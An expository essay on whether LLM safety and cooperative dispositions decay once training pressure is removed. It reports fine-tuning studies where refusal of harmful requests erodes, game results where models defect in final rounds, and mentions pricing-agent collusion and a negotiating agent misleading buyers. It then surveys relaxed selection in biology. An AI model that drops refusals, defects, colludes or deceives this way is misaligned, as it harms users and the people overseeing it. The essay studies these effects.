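# Do cooperative dispositions in trained models decay when the pressure that shaped them is removed?

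## What it would mean for a cooperative disposition to decay

A large language model is a program that has learned, from a very large body of text, to predict how a text continues. The companies that build these models then train them further to act as assistants, which includes helping the user, telling the truth, declining harmful requests and accepting correction from the people responsible for them. After that, customers adapt the model to their own tasks, developers use its answers to train other models, and it runs as an agent in places where nobody rewards it for behaving well. The question of whether its behavior lasts under those conditions closely resembles one in biology about relaxed selection, which is the weakening or removal of a source of selection that had been important in maintaining a trait.

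In *Group-Balanced Supervised Fine-Tuning for Knowledge-Intensive Domains*, Heimann and Jacob (2026) report a small case of the problem. They trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, a small assistant model from Alibaba, on 2,000 problems from GSM8K, a standard collection of school mathematics problems with worked solutions. Before this training, the model declined 95.5% of 420 harmful requests. Afterwards it declined 81.0%, averaged over five runs, while its mathematics score rose from 58.2% to 68.4%. One GSM8K problem, reprinted in *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability* (Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues, 2026), asks for a woman's monthly garbage bill given two trash bins, one recycling bin, a discount for the elderly and a fine. It has nothing to do with harmful requests. Training on GSM8K does not always cause this loss. Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, a model of similar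 size from Meta, still declined 97.8% of the harmful requests afterwards.

### How a model comes by its conduct

A model's behaviour depends on its weights, the numbers that determine how it turns an input into probabilities for the next word or piece of a word. The Qwen model has about three billion of them. Training changes the weights in small steps, each of which makes some outputs more probable and others less.

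In pretraining, the first and longest stage, the model learns to predict ordinary text. It can then continue almost any document but does not reliably answer questions, and may respond to one with more questions. Post-training turns it into an assistant, usually by two methods. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains the model to reproduce example answers, which may be refusals when the request is harmful. In reinforcement learning (RL), the model writes several answers of its own. A person, another model or an automatic check scores them, and training makes the high-scoring answers more likely.

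Fine-tuning is further training of a model that has already been trained, such as when a law firm adapts a finished assistant to its contracts. A checkpoint is a copy of the model's weights that developers save during training. Heimann and Jacob compared a checkpoint from before the mathematics training with one from after it.

During post-training, refusal examples and low scores for harmful answers correct the weights whenever the model departs from the wanted behavior. The maintaining pressure on a disposition is anything that corrects such departures, in training or in use. Training on the mathematics problems applied no such pressure, because it rewarded correct solutions and did not correct changes in how the model handled harmful requests.

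### What counts as a cooperative disposition

From here on, "cooperative disposition" means a model's stable tendency to help, be honest, avoid harm, accept oversight or contribute to a joint good, even when it gains nothing by doing so. A model gains when it gets a higher score in training or a higher payoff in a game, whether or not it wants either. This definition covers two bodies of research that rarely cite each other.

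Research on safety conduct most often measures refusal, largely because refusals are easy to count, while honesty and acceptance of oversight need more elaborate tests. Refusal is an imperfect measure even of harmlessness. As Vishnubhotla and colleagues point out, a model can also respond safely by explaining the danger and offering general guidance, and a model that refused everything would be harmless but useless.

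The other concerns games in which each player does better by not cooperating. In the prisoner's dilemma in Affonso's *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (2026), two players who cooperate get 3 points each and two who defect get 1 each. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the other player gets nothing. Each player therefore scores higher by defecting, whatever the other does (5 instead of 3, or 1 instead of 0), but two defectors end up worse off than two cooperators. Public goods games extend the problem to groups. *Moral Hazard in Multi-Agent Language Models* (2026) describes them as games where individuals can benefit from a shared return while contributing too little to it.

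Cooperating often is weak evidence of a disposition, because cooperation can serve a player's own interest. Affonso's 25 models cooperated at rates from 1.5% to 71.5%, and some with fairly similar overall rates behaved very differently in the last round of a ten-round game. Early in such a game, a player may cooperate to keep the other side cooperating, but that reason is gone by round ten. Gemini 3 Pro cooperated more than 54% of the time through round nine and never in round ten, whereas Claude Opus 4.6 still cooperated 56.9% of the time in round ten. Only Claude's pattern fits the definition, and even there Affonso allows that the Claude models may just not apply end-of-game reasoning to this choice.

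*Cooperation Without Adaptation* (2026) tests for the same distinction in a game where a group must reach a target to avoid a possible loss. It examines moments when contributing cannot raise a player's own payoff, because there is no risk or the outcome is already settled. It also cautions that apparent cooperation may be an artefact of the prompt. Stating a group target and a number of rounds may suggest an equal split, and a model that simply reproduces that split will look cooperative.

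Older descriptions of the idea include more than this. *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* (2022) lists helping strangers, returning help and taking an intrinsic interest in others reaching their goals. Persistence is also not always desirable. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) treats collusion, such as pricing programs keeping prices high at customers' expense, as cooperation that people should want to prevent. Cooperation in games and refusal may not rise and fall together, so a result about one is evidence about the other only if somebody has measured both.

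### How the pressure goes away

Maintaining pressure can disappear by three routes, and they act on different things.

Training may continue on a different task, as in the mathematics case. It starts from the model's existing weights, and each further step changes them to improve performance on the new task. The new stage, whether SFT or RL, removes the pressure on refusal if its examples and scores have nothing to do with refusing.

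A developer may instead use distillation, which trains a new model (the student) on the outputs of the old one (the teacher). The student does not inherit the teacher's weights and can learn only from the answers it sees. If those answers are all solutions to equations, they include none of the teacher's refusals, and experiments are needed to find out whether the student acquires any of the teacher's disposition.

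The weights may also stay fixed while the model is deployed in a setting that rewards uncooperative behaviour. For example, an agent that negotiates for a seller may close more sales by misleading buyers. In this case, the model's input changes: the instructions, the record of earlier moves, the behaviour of other agents, and the stated rewards.

Frozen weights do not decay by themselves. A checkpoint stored on a disk for ten years still contains the same numbers, and copying it introduces no mutations, whereas each new generation of an animal population brings new variation. If a model with fixed weights behaves worse on Friday than on Monday, the cause is the input, randomness in its word choice, or the software around it. The company may also have started using a different checkpoint under the same product name.

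We therefore need to separate a change in the weights from a change in what the model expresses. Gemini 3 Pro's weights were the same in round ten as in round nine, so any change in its conduct between those rounds was a change in expression. Biologists call it plastic loss when a trait goes unexpressed because its cues are missing but the capacity for it remains. The simplest test for plastic loss is to restore the cues. If the old conduct returns at once under the old conditions, without training, the weights still support it. If it does not return, further training has probably altered something, and relearning can help determine how much.

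Selection among models can look like decay too. If a company keeps whichever agents earn most, the share of cooperative agents in use may fall even though no agent has changed. Differences between successive models can also be mistaken for decay. Affonso measured 50.3% cooperation in OpenAI's GPT-4o Mini and 1.5% in the later GPT-5 Nano, but these are different models, so the gap does not show that a disposition decayed in either.

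### Removed pressure and reversed pressure

A cooperative disposition decays, in the strict sense, when it weakens after the pressure that shaped it is removed, meaning that nothing rewards it any longer. If training instead rewards the opposite behavior, the pressure has been reversed, and the resulting loss is new learning rather than decay. For example, a model trained on harmful requests paired with helpful answers learns to comply with such requests.

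In *Unforgotten Safety*, Alssum, Itani and colleagues (2025) tested both conditions. They trained LLaMA2-7B to refuse harmful requests, fine-tuned it on a harmless task, and then repeated the fine-tuning with harmful examples making up a tenth of the data. The figures below are harmful-response rates, the share of harmful test requests that a model complied with.

| Further training | Harmless data only | One tenth harmful |
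|---|---|---|
| Mathematics problems | 66.0% | 76.7% |
| Sentiment of film reviews | 6.2% | 78.3% |
| Writing code | 46.4% | 86.9% |

With film reviews, nearly all the damage came from the tenth of the data that was harmful, whereas with mathematics the harmless data alone caused most of it. The low figure for harmless film reviews may be partly due to the task, which teaches the model to answer with a label. But the contrast is large enough to show that results from training that includes harmful data cannot be used to measure decay.

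The line between removed pressure and opposing pressure is less clear than the definitions suggest, because training on harmless examples can change the weights in ways that weaken refusal. *When Safety Routing Breaks* (2026) found that avoiding the updates that conflicted most with refusal lowered the harmful-response rate in one setting from 83.0% to 54.2%. Conflict therefore made the loss of refusal worse, but general drift was enough to disrupt refusal without it. The classification depends on what the training rewards, so arithmetic training that weakens refusal as a side effect still counts as removed pressure.

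A model deployed where deception is advantageous has a reason to deceive, but deployment alone doesn't change its weights. If the developer then trains it on the conversations where deception succeeded, that training pushes the weights away from cooperation.

In some experiments, the pressure is never removed. Alssum and colleagues tested methods that replay stored safety examples throughout the new training, and one of them held the harmful-response rate to 0.5% after training on mathematics. That is an impressive remedy, but it is little evidence that refusal persists without the pressure, since the replayed examples were still training the model to refuse.

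### How to measure decay

The least that a study needs is the level of the disposition before the change and the level after it, on the same test. Persistence is how much of the disposition remains, and judging it takes a control as well, because further training can shift behaviour for reasons unconnected with the disposition. One useful control is a model that never had the training in question but goes through the same further training. Write *D* for the level in the model with the disposition and *C* for the level in the control. Then

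persistence = (*D* after − *C* after) / (*D* before − *C* before).

A value of 1 means the original training makes as much difference as it ever did, and 0 means it makes none. A hypothetical example shows why the choice of measure matters. Suppose two methods each teach a model to refuse, and both models and an untaught control then receive the same mathematics training.

| Harmful requests refused (invented) | Method A | Method B | Control |
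|---|---|---|---|
| Before mathematics | 95% | 70% | 20% |
| After mathematics | 70% | 60% | 10% |
| Fall, in percentage points | 25 | 10 | 10 |
| Persistence | 60/75 = 0.8 | 50/50 = 1.0 | – |

After the mathematics training, A still refuses more requests than B, 70% compared with 60%, but B's refusal rate fell less. The control suggests that B's teaching lost none of its effect, since a model without it fell just as far. A is the better choice for public use, but anyone asking which kind of training lasts has reason to look at B. B's smaller fall may partly reflect its lower starting rate, because the requests that only A refused at the start may be the ones that any model stops refusing first. A fairer comparison would stop A's refusal training early, at a checkpoint that refuses 70% of requests, as B did at the start, and then train both models on the mathematics.

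The conflict appears in real data. In *When Safety Becomes An Outlier*, Zhang, Abdullah and colleagues (2026) trained versions of Qwen2.5-7B to handle harmful requests in different ways, then trained each version on the same kind of harmless instructions. The version taught to explain what was wrong with a request had a harmful-response rate of 28.8% before the harmless training and 58.7% after it. The version taught stock refusals, in a variant meant to make refusal reach beyond the first few words, went from 64.8% to 76.4%. The model trained on explanatory answers was safer at both points but deteriorated more, by about 30 percentage points compared with 12.

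A second kind of control tests whether the change is specific to the disposition. Heimann and Jacob also gave their model 350 harmless prompts, some of which sounded dangerous. Its refusal rate on these fell from 19.8% to 7.3%, a drop of 12.5 points, compared with 14.5 points for harmful prompts. The gap between the two rates, a rough index of how well the model told the prompts apart, shrank only from 75.7 to 73.7 points. The mathematics training mostly reduced the model's general readiness to refuse. The model did answer more harmful requests, but the small change in the gap is weak evidence that it forgot which requests are harmful.

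Scoring can also go wrong. Vishnubhotla and colleagues trained a Qwen model on multiple-choice science questions and found that one checkpoint answered safety questions mostly with single characters. An automatic judge marked many of these answers as unsafe, so a loss of coherence looked like a loss of safety. In the same study, a Llama model trained on GSM8K finished with a lower harmful-response rate than the original on one set of test requests and a higher rate on another. *SafeTune* (2026), a software library for testing and repairing fine-tuned models, uses several benchmarks for this reason. The timing of the test also matters. In the Canadian team's experiments, harmful responses generally became more common in the first two passes through the data and rarer later, so a single "after" measurement can show a model at its worst.

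The speed at which a model relearns to refuse can show how much of the disposition it lost, which its refusal rate alone cannot. Suppose two models have both fallen from 95% refusal to 60%, and each is then trained on refusal examples again. The first returns to 95% after 20 examples, while the second needs 1,000, as many as a control model that never learned to refuse. The first model had kept most of the machinery for refusing but had stopped using it on some requests, whereas the second had to build it again.

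## Why traits persist or disappear when selection on them stops

Darwin observed that many organisms keep parts that seem to have lost their use. He expected natural selection to shrink such parts, because building them takes energy. He also cautioned that a part may have several functions, or take on a new one, and so outlast the function that first made it useful. His contemporary George Romanes allowed that an unused trait might decay either because selection worked against it or because selection on it stopped. Until the late 1990s, biologists usually assumed that selection had stopped and that unused traits faded gradually.

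Lahti, Johnson and colleagues (2009), in *Relaxed selection in the wild*, recount this history and argue that the assumption was mistaken. They reviewed studies of wild populations and found that selection had helped to reduce the unused trait in most of the studies that had looked for such an effect. The proportion may be lower among unused traits in general, because researchers may be more inclined to look where a trait has vanished quickly. But the finding means that knowing a trait has lost its reward is not enough to predict what will happen to it. Biologists can often predict which way a trait will evolve when a strong new source of selection appears, but when a source disappears, the outcome depends on everything else that acts on the trait.

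### What remains after one source of selection goes

An organism's fitness is roughly the number of offspring it can expect to leave. Lahti and colleagues treat selection on a trait as the sum of several forces, each with its own strength and direction. Suppose good eyesight raises an animal's fitness by 5% because it helps the animal find food and by 2% because it helps it avoid predators, but lowers fitness by 1% because eyes use energy. The net gain is 6%. If the animal no longer needs sight to find food, the net gain falls to 1%, and selection still maintains the eyes. If the predators also disappear, the eyes reduce fitness by 1%, and selection works against them.

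For a trait that varies in size or intensity, the same idea gives a curve of fitness against the trait's value that peaks at the value selection had been maintaining. Removing one source of selection can change that curve in several ways.

| What the curve looks like afterwards | Example | Expected decay |
|---|---|---|
| Flat, so that no size is better than another | An extreme case, less likely in nature than the next one | Slow |
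| Flat below the old peak, while larger sizes still lower fitness | Escape behavior where there are no predators | Slow |
| Same peak, gentler slopes | Courtship displays that females see poorly in murky water | Slowest, or none |
| Peak at a smaller size | Pollen in plants that no longer need it to fertilize the egg but still need it to form the seed's food store | Fast |
| Smaller peak size, gentler slopes and a flat stretch | Eyes of cavefish | Fast, perhaps leaving a remnant |

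Lahti and colleagues could not properly test these predicted speeds against field data, because few studies had measured how much the unused trait reduced fitness, and in many it was unknown how long selection had been relaxed.

### Costs and shared foundations

A constitutive cost is a disadvantage that a trait carries in every environment, whether or not the trait is useful there. Some *Culex* mosquitoes resist insecticide by producing an altered form of acetylcholinesterase, an enzyme of the nervous system. Insecticide does not disable the altered enzyme, but this form does the enzyme's normal job less well. Partly for this reason, resistant mosquitoes are smaller as adults, less likely to survive the winter and more likely to be eaten by predators. Resistance is still an advantage overall where people spray, but when they stop, mosquitoes with the ordinary enzyme often do better.

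The harm a trait does whether or not it is used can shrink with time. The longer a trait has existed, the more opportunity there has been for compensatory mutations, which offset its side effects. In one population of potato beetles in New England, one harmful side effect of insecticide resistance weakened within a few years, apparently through such mutations. An old trait may therefore decay more slowly than a new one, even if both are now useless.

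A contingent cost arises only in certain environments, and the change that makes a trait useless may also make it harmful. When threespine sticklebacks colonized lakes from the sea, they met fewer predatory fish and had less need for the bony plates that protect their sides. Growing these plates slows a young fish's growth in fresh water but not in salt water, possibly because fresh water contains too few of the ions needed to build them.

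A trait that is still useful can also disappear if it becomes harmful in a new way. *Combating the Assumption of Evolutionary Progress* (Johnson, Lahti and Blumstein, 2012) describes field crickets in Hawaii, where a parasitic fly finds males by their song. A mutation that leaves males' wings unable to produce song spread rapidly on Kauai, although females still prefer males that sing. Silent males mate by waiting near a singer and intercepting the females that approach. Because song still attracts females, this case is closer to reversed pressure than to removed pressure.

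Some unused traits persist because they share genes or developmental pathways with traits that are still useful. Lahti and colleagues call this buttressing pleiotropy. They think it is likely for behavior because animals use much of the same nervous and hormonal machinery to find mates, avoid predators and get food. A mutation that removed the fear of snakes by damaging that machinery would probably impair other behaviors too.

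However, when they wrote, nobody had directly demonstrated buttressing pleiotropy in a natural population. A possible case is dodder (*Cuscuta*), a parasite that feeds on other plants. Its photosynthesis genes appear to be under strong purifying selection, meaning that selection still removes mutations that damage them. The genes must therefore still benefit the plant. They may support some other useful trait, or the plant may still gain from photosynthesis in a way that botanists have overlooked. The genetic evidence alone does not distinguish between these explanations.

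Shared genes can also speed up the loss of a trait. In the Mexican cavefish *Astyanax*, the same genes affect the eyes and the eye sockets, neither of which is useful in the dark, so if either reduces fitness, selection against it also acts on the other. Stronger signaling from another gene, *sonic hedgehog*, gives the fish more taste buds but kills cells in the developing lens. If selection favors more taste buds in a cave, the eyes may degenerate as a side effect, even if they barely reduce fitness themselves. To predict what happens to an unused trait, a biologist therefore has to know which other traits its genes affect, and whether a change in those genes strengthens or weakens each one.

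### Mutation, drift and migration

A trait can decay even when it doesn't reduce fitness. Mutations damage the genes behind it, and selection no longer removes the damaged versions. Some of these can then spread through genetic drift, the random change in how common a gene variant is in a population. Johnson and colleagues point out that a random mutation is more likely to harm a working structure than to preserve or improve it. For example, four-limbed animals probably evolved their limbs only once, but lizards and snakes alone may have lost limbs as many as 25 times.

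Primates lost the ability to make vitamin C because their fruit diet supplied more than enough of it, and mutations accumulated in a gene needed to produce it, according to Ellers, Kiers and colleagues (2012) in *Ecological interactions drive evolutionary loss of traits*. The loss has no visible effect as long as the diet continues, but sailors of the fifteenth to eighteenth centuries got scurvy on voyages without fresh fruit and vegetables. Ellers and colleagues call this kind of loss compensated trait loss, because an outside source still supplies the function that the organism can no longer perform. They suspect that biologists miss many such cases, since an observer who checks only whether the function is present will find nothing wrong.

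Gene flow, the arrival of genes from other populations, can replace a trait faster than local mutation. After a cleanup removed cadmium pollution from one site, the local *Limnodrilus* worms lost their resistance to the metal within 9 to 18 generations. The worm population had also shrunk, and many non-resistant worms probably moved in, so selection against resistance need not explain the whole loss. Migration can also preserve a trait if newcomers keep reintroducing it from a place where it is still useful.

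After a trait is lost, the cause is often hard to identify. Swamp loosestrife, a wetland plant, has lost sexual reproduction several times at the northern edge of its range. Johnson and colleagues set out three explanations: the mutations responsible made no difference to fitness, they saved resources for asexual growth, or they were harmful and spread by chance because the populations were small. The asexual populations have little genetic variation, which fits the third explanation but doesn't confirm it, because asexual reproduction could itself have reduced the variation.

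### Plastic loss and the eight possible outcomes

In all of these cases the genes changed. Plastic loss, by contrast, leaves the capacity for a trait intact. Moose that grow up where people have exterminated the predators are less watchful, even when they meet predators as adults. But mothers that lose calves to returning wolves quickly become more vigilant, which shows that they had kept the capacity for vigilance.

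Plastic loss is not always so easy to reverse. Wingless worker ants carry the genes for wings but can't grow them once they have developed as workers. An observer may also be unable to distinguish plastic loss from genetic loss. *The Evolution of Reversible Switches in the Presence of Irreversible Mimics* (Lancaster and Masel, 2009) explains that a reversible "off" state and a mutation that destroys the function can have identical effects on fitness in the short term. They differ when conditions change back, because only an organism that still has the switch can turn the function on again.

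Selection cannot act directly on a trait that is never expressed, unless maintaining the capacity for it reduces fitness. Lahti and colleagues therefore expect plastic traits, whose expression depends on the environment, to last longer than others. They predict that unused behavior will usually outlast unused body parts, because behavior tends to be more plastic than anatomy and may benefit more from buttressing pleiotropy, in which selection on other traits preserves the genes they share.

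Their framework has eight outcomes, which shade into one another. A trait can also pass from one to the next over time.

| Outcome | Example |
|---|---|
| The trait persists because another source of selection maintains it | Hearing in asexual bushcrickets, which no longer listen for mates but may still listen for bats |
| It persists in modified form, with a new function | Wings of flightless steamer-ducks, which the birds use as oars |
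| It persists with no known function | Feeding structures in some worm larvae that do not feed |
| Expression falls, but the capacity remains | Vigilance in moose |
| Expression stops entirely through a change in development | Wings in worker ants |
| Evolution reduces part of a set of traits, and expression of the rest falls | Rejection of foreign eggs by weaverbirds living without cuckoos |
| Evolution leaves a remnant that normally goes unexpressed | Eyes of cave mollies |
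| The trait disappears | Hemoglobin in icefishes |

Behavior can be a misleading guide to whether an ability has been lost. On islands without cuckoos, the weaverbirds became worse at rejecting foreign eggs, but their ability to recognize an odd egg was intact. Their own eggs had become less uniform and distinctive, so foreign ones no longer stood out. Cave mollies live in complete darkness and have reduced eyes, but they can still see, and even choose mates by sight, when researchers put them in the light.

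A trait may shrink to a remnant and persist because reducing it further would lower fitness more than keeping what is left. Decay can also be abrupt, because many losses involve regulatory genes, which control when and where other genes are active. One mutation in such a gene can remove a large part of a trait at once. In some wild fruit flies, two to seven changed DNA letters near a single gene were enough to eliminate a wing spot.

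### How much difference a cost makes

A simple calculation shows how much neutral and costly decay differ. A population has *N* = 10,000 haploid organisms, which carry one copy of each gene. A trait depends on 10 genes, and a mutation that disables any one of them abolishes it. Such mutations occur at a rate of one in a million per gene per generation, so the total rate is *U* = 10 × 0.000001 = 0.00001. Every organism starts with the trait, and no mutation repairs a damaged gene. *Polygenic adaptation* studies how populations respond to a sudden change in their environment, using the same genetic set-up, in which one mutation in any of several genes is enough to change the trait.

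If the trait costs nothing, the expected share of organisms that still have it after *t* generations is

(1 − *U*)^*t* ≈ e^(−*Ut*),

which falls to one half when *t* = ln 2 / *U* ≈ 0.693 / 0.00001, or about 69,000 generations. Population size does not appear in the formula. A larger population produces more mutations, but each has a correspondingly smaller chance of spreading to everyone by drift, and the two effects cancel. The result is an average over many populations. A single population of this size would typically keep the trait in nearly all its members for a long time and then lose it as one damaged gene drifted through.

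Now suppose that the trait reduces fitness, so that an organism without it has an advantage of *s* = 1%. The population produces *NU* = 0.1 new loss mutations per generation, and most of them die out by chance while they are still rare. If the number of offspring per organism follows a Poisson distribution (the usual model for counts of independent random events), a new mutation with a small advantage spreads through the whole population with a probability of about 2*s*, which here is 2%. *Fixation probability of a beneficial mutation conferring decreased generation time* extends this approximation to changing environments. With a probability of 2%, successful mutations arise at a rate of 0.1 × 0.02 = 0.002 per generation, and there is an even chance that one has arisen after 0.693 / 0.002 ≈ 350 generations. The wait is 2*Ns* = 200 times shorter than in the neutral case.

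A successful mutation still has to spread. The ratio of organisms without the trait to those with it grows by about 1% per generation, so going from 1 in 10,000 to all but 1 in 10,000 takes about

2 ln(*N*) / *s* = 2 × 9.21 / 0.01 ≈ 1,800 generations.

A successful mutation now takes longer to spread than to appear. The figure assumes smooth growth from a single copy, which makes it somewhat too high, because mutations that survive their first generations have usually spread faster than average by chance. Correcting for this gives around 1,200 generations. Other successful mutations may appear meanwhile and shorten the process further. Even with smooth growth, half the population would lack the trait after about 1,300 generations, compared with 69,000 when keeping the trait does not reduce fitness.

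If the trait reduces fitness by only 0.1%, a mutation that removes it and goes on to spread typically takes about 3,500 generations to appear and some 18,000 more to spread. Even so, the trait disappears much faster than it would by neutral loss. If the advantage of losing the trait is smaller than about 1/*N*, where *N* is the population size, it no longer matters because drift outweighs selection. In a population of 10,000, that threshold is about 0.01%.

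Very small disadvantages can therefore matter in large populations. *Evolutionary bioenergetics of sporulation* (Karakoç, Shoemaker and Lennon, 2026) reports this for bacterial spores. Some bacteria survive starvation by turning into spores. Forming a spore and later reviving uses about a tenth of the cell's energy budget. While food is plentiful, the genes for this are mostly inactive, and neutral models, which leave out selection, predict that mutations would take up to about 100 million generations to destroy the ability. But the cell must still copy the unused DNA at every division. Deleting it saves a little energy, so selection may favor the deletion.

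Karakoç and colleagues compared how fast deletions and neutral single-letter changes spread to the whole population. They used the general form of the speed-up in the worked example, 2*Ns* / (1 − e^(−2*Ns*)), which is close to 2*Ns* when selection is strong and approaches 1 as selection approaches zero. In *Bacillus*, single-letter changes occur nearly three times as often as deletions, so a deletion needs a speed-up of about 2.8 to match them. Deletions of around a thousand letters, a typical length for a gene, exceed that. The researchers calculated this from estimates of energy use and population size and did not observe the deletions spreading. Their calculation shows that keeping a trait can be a disadvantage even when it is switched off. *Phosphorelay changes and plasticity underlie the life history evolution of Bacillus subtilis* (Sagarin, Ouanemalay and colleagues, 2025) reports that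 spore production had fallen by the fourth transfer in laboratory cultures that often received fresh nutrients, though the experiment involved plasticity as well as genetic change.

### Traits that organisms need only rarely

Many traits are needed only occasionally. A bacterium that can form spores, for example, may live through thousands of generations of plenty before it next needs them to survive a famine. Masel, King and Maughan (2007), in *The loss of adaptive plasticity during long periods of environmental stasis*, calculated how often the need must recur for such an ability to last.

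In their model, a population of constant size *N* has an adaptive response to a change in its environment. Mutations destroy the response at rate *m*, and organisms without it have an advantage *s* while conditions are stable. Changes come at random, at an average rate of *θ* per generation, and each one kills every organism that lacks the response. Any organisms that still have it refill the population, and the decay starts again. If none do, the population dies out. The population's survival therefore depends on how long the gaps between changes are compared with *τ*, the expected time for the response to disappear if conditions never changed.

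For a single population, Masel and colleagues found that the response lasts for an average of at least 100 million generations if *τ* > 18/*θ*. The average gap between changes, 1/*θ*, must therefore be less than an eighteenth of the time the response would take to disappear. If *τ* is 18,000 generations, for example, the need has to recur more than once every 1,000 generations on average. The result applies to populations large enough to produce more than one new loss mutation per generation and to experience many changes in *N* generations.

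The margin has to be this wide because the gaps vary, and one very long gap is enough to destroy the response. When changes arrive at random at a constant rate, the chance that a given gap is more than 18 times the average is e^(−18), or about one in 66 million. If the average gap were *τ*/2, about one gap in every seven or eight would be longer than *τ*.

The condition is much easier to meet in a metapopulation, a set of local populations that exchange migrants. There, *τ* > 1.3/*θ* is enough, presumably because a group that still has the response can replace one that has lost it. In the example above, the need would then have to recur only about once every 14,000 generations.

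The tolerable gap is much shorter if maintaining the response lowers fitness. Population size has little effect on *τ*, which grows only with the logarithm of *N*. *τ* depends mainly on the term 1/(*m* + *s*/2). With *m* = 0.00001, the total mutation rate in the worked example, this term is 100,000 generations if maintaining the response doesn't lower fitness and about 200 if it lowers fitness by 1%. The logarithmic part of *τ* changes the exact ratio, but with that 1% reduction the response probably has to be useful hundreds of times as often.

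Population size matters more in other models. King and Masel (2007), in *The evolution of bet-hedging adaptations to rare scenarios*, studied organisms that switch at random into a form suited to a rare environment, as insurance. Evolution favors switching over not switching by a ratio of at least *R* roughly when *sN* > ln *R* and *θN* > √*R*, where *s* is now the advantage of having switched when the rare environment arrives. For a ratio of 100 in a population of 10,000, the second condition requires that environment to occur at least once every 1,000 generations. In a population ten times as large, once every 10,000 generations would be enough.

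Larger populations are not always safer, however. *Surviving environmental change* examines a gene variant that reduces fitness and that organisms need only after a sudden environmental change. In populations smaller than one divided by the fitness reduction (100 organisms for a 1% reduction), selection barely affects the variant, so it may persist by drift. Selection removes it more efficiently in larger populations, which may therefore be more likely to die out when the change comes. This risk disappears only in populations so large that mutation produces the variant anew in almost every generation.

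Slow adaptation can also protect a rarely used response. Rago, Kouvaris and colleagues (2019) argue in *How adaptive plasticity evolves when selected against* that a population that adapts quickly to whatever works best in each new environment loses responses it will need at the next change, while one that changes little in each environment can keep them, even if they reduce fitness in the short term. How much a population changes during a stable period may therefore matter as much as how long the period lasts.

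## How fast unused traits were lost, and which outlasted the rest

Biologists can rarely observe a wild population from the time a source of selection disappears. More often they compare a population that lives without a predator or parasite with one that still faces it, and use historical or geological records to date the separation. That date sets a maximum on how long a lost trait took to disappear, or a minimum on how long a surviving trait can last. If ground squirrels have lived without snakes for 70,000 years and no longer resist snake venom, the resistance took at most 70,000 years to disappear, and perhaps far less. If they still recognize snakes, recognition can last at least 70,000 years.

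The cases below come from Lahti and colleagues and from *The persistence and evolutionary consequences of vestigial behaviours* (Rayner, Sturiale and Bailey, 2022), a review of behaviors that remain after they stop being useful.

| Animal, and what it no longer faces | Time | Lost or reduced | Still present |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Limnodrilus* worms, cadmium | 9–18 generations | Resistance to cadmium | – |
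| Water fleas, heavy predation by fish | About 10 years | Response to the smell of fish | The same response, in 1 of 10 clones |
| Guppies, many predators | 16 years, about 50 generations | Inconspicuous male coloring | Swimming in schools |
| Village weaverbirds, cuckoos | At least 100–200 years | Distinctive egg colors | Recognition of foreign eggs |
| Threespine sticklebacks, many predatory fish | Up to 20,000 years | Bony armor | Responses to predators |
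| California ground squirrels, snakes | 70,000–300,000 years | Venom resistance | Recognition of snakes |
| Arctic ground squirrels, snakes | About 3 million years | Venom resistance and recognition of snakes | – |

California ground squirrels from the Lake Tahoe basin, which has no predatory snakes, still throw sand at rattlesnakes. Squirrels from snake-free populations are even wary of sticks that look like snakes. Arctic ground squirrels inspect a rattlesnake in a relaxed posture and show no sign of recognizing it as a predator. The two species differ in other ways, so comparing them doesn't show how recognition declines over time in a single lineage. Some birds still reject foreign eggs after living without brood parasites for about 3 million years, so that is not a general limit on how long an unused behavior can last.

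If the California squirrels breed at one or two years old, 70,000 years is 35,000 to 70,000 generations. In the worked example of neutral decay, a trait took about 69,000 generations to disappear from half the population. Snake recognition could therefore have lasted this long even if nothing maintained it. Venom resistance almost vanished over the same period, which suggests it reduced fitness or mutations could destroy it more easily.

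Neutral decay can also be faster than in that example. Lahti and colleagues describe the first two field studies to measure it, both of sexual function in plants. After nine generations, sexual function in wild radish had become more variable, but its average had fallen too little to rule out chance. Trembling aspens can spread for a long time as clones, without sex. Researchers counted viable pollen in clones of different ages and estimated that sexual fitness fell by between 0.01% and 0.1% a year. If the rate stayed constant, half of it would be lost in about 7,000 years at the slower rate and 700 at the faster one.

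### Does behavior outlast anatomy?

In the guppies, weaverbirds, sticklebacks and California squirrels, a physical trait changed while the related behavior remained. Biologists have often remarked on this pattern, but Rayner and colleagues note that nobody has tested it quantitatively.

Hawaii's silent crickets provide some of the best evidence that a behavior can persist after it stops being useful. Their silence protects them from a parasitic fly that finds crickets by their song. It has evolved repeatedly and on several islands, always through changes to the wings. At least three separate mutations flattened the structures that produce sound, and other males have small or curled wings that don't engage properly. As far as Rayner and colleagues know, no population has become silent by ceasing to move its wings. Even after about 50 generations, some silent males put as much effort into these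 useless movements as singing males do, although the movements use energy.

A male that stopped moving his wings would also have escaped the fly, and would have saved energy, so the wing movements must be harder to lose than the sound. This is probably because the neurons that produce the rhythm also take part in other behaviors, so a mutation that disrupted them would do wider damage. That would be buttressing pleiotropy, but this explanation is only an inference from how such networks work.

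Anatomy might go first for a simpler reason. A male needs both a working wing and the movement to sing, so losing either silences him. Once the wing no longer works, moving it no longer attracts flies, and most of the selection against the movement disappears. On Santa Catalina Island, off Baja California, a rattlesnake with only a remnant of a rattle still shakes its tail when people approach. In such cases the loss of the body part protects the behavior, so the order of loss doesn't show that behavior is inherently more durable.

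One substantial exception is a behavior in water fleas that appears only when its cue is present, and that became rarer within a decade. Biologists hatched the animals from dormant eggs laid at different times and preserved in lake sediment. Of ten clones (lines of genetically identical animals) from a period of heavy fish predation, six changed their response to light when the water contained chemical traces of fish. None of ten clones from about three years earlier did so, and only one of ten from ten years later did. With so few clones, the size of the fall is uncertain. The ability to detect the chemicals may itself reduce fitness, in which case selection was acting against it.

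Guppies in one experiment still schooled normally about 50 generations after researchers moved them to a stream with fewer predators. In another population, antipredator behavior declined over about 100 generations, so the first experiment may have been too short for schooling to change. Several damselfly species that escaped from predatory fish no longer recognize fish as predators.

In the asexual bushcricket *Poecilimon intermedius*, behavior has decayed further than anatomy. Females barely approach the song of males of a related species, although their hearing organs, which have shrunk and lost some receptor cells, can still detect it.

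Biologists also tend to judge behavior and anatomy by different standards. They can measure a slightly smaller bone and report a reduction, but they may record a behavior as present if they see it at all. Desert bighorn sheep, for example, still groom to remove ticks, which have apparently been absent for hundreds or thousands of years, but they groom less than other hoofed animals of similar size. Rayner and colleagues recommend repeated measurements because an animal may perform a behavior perfectly but less often, or only in response to a stronger stimulus.

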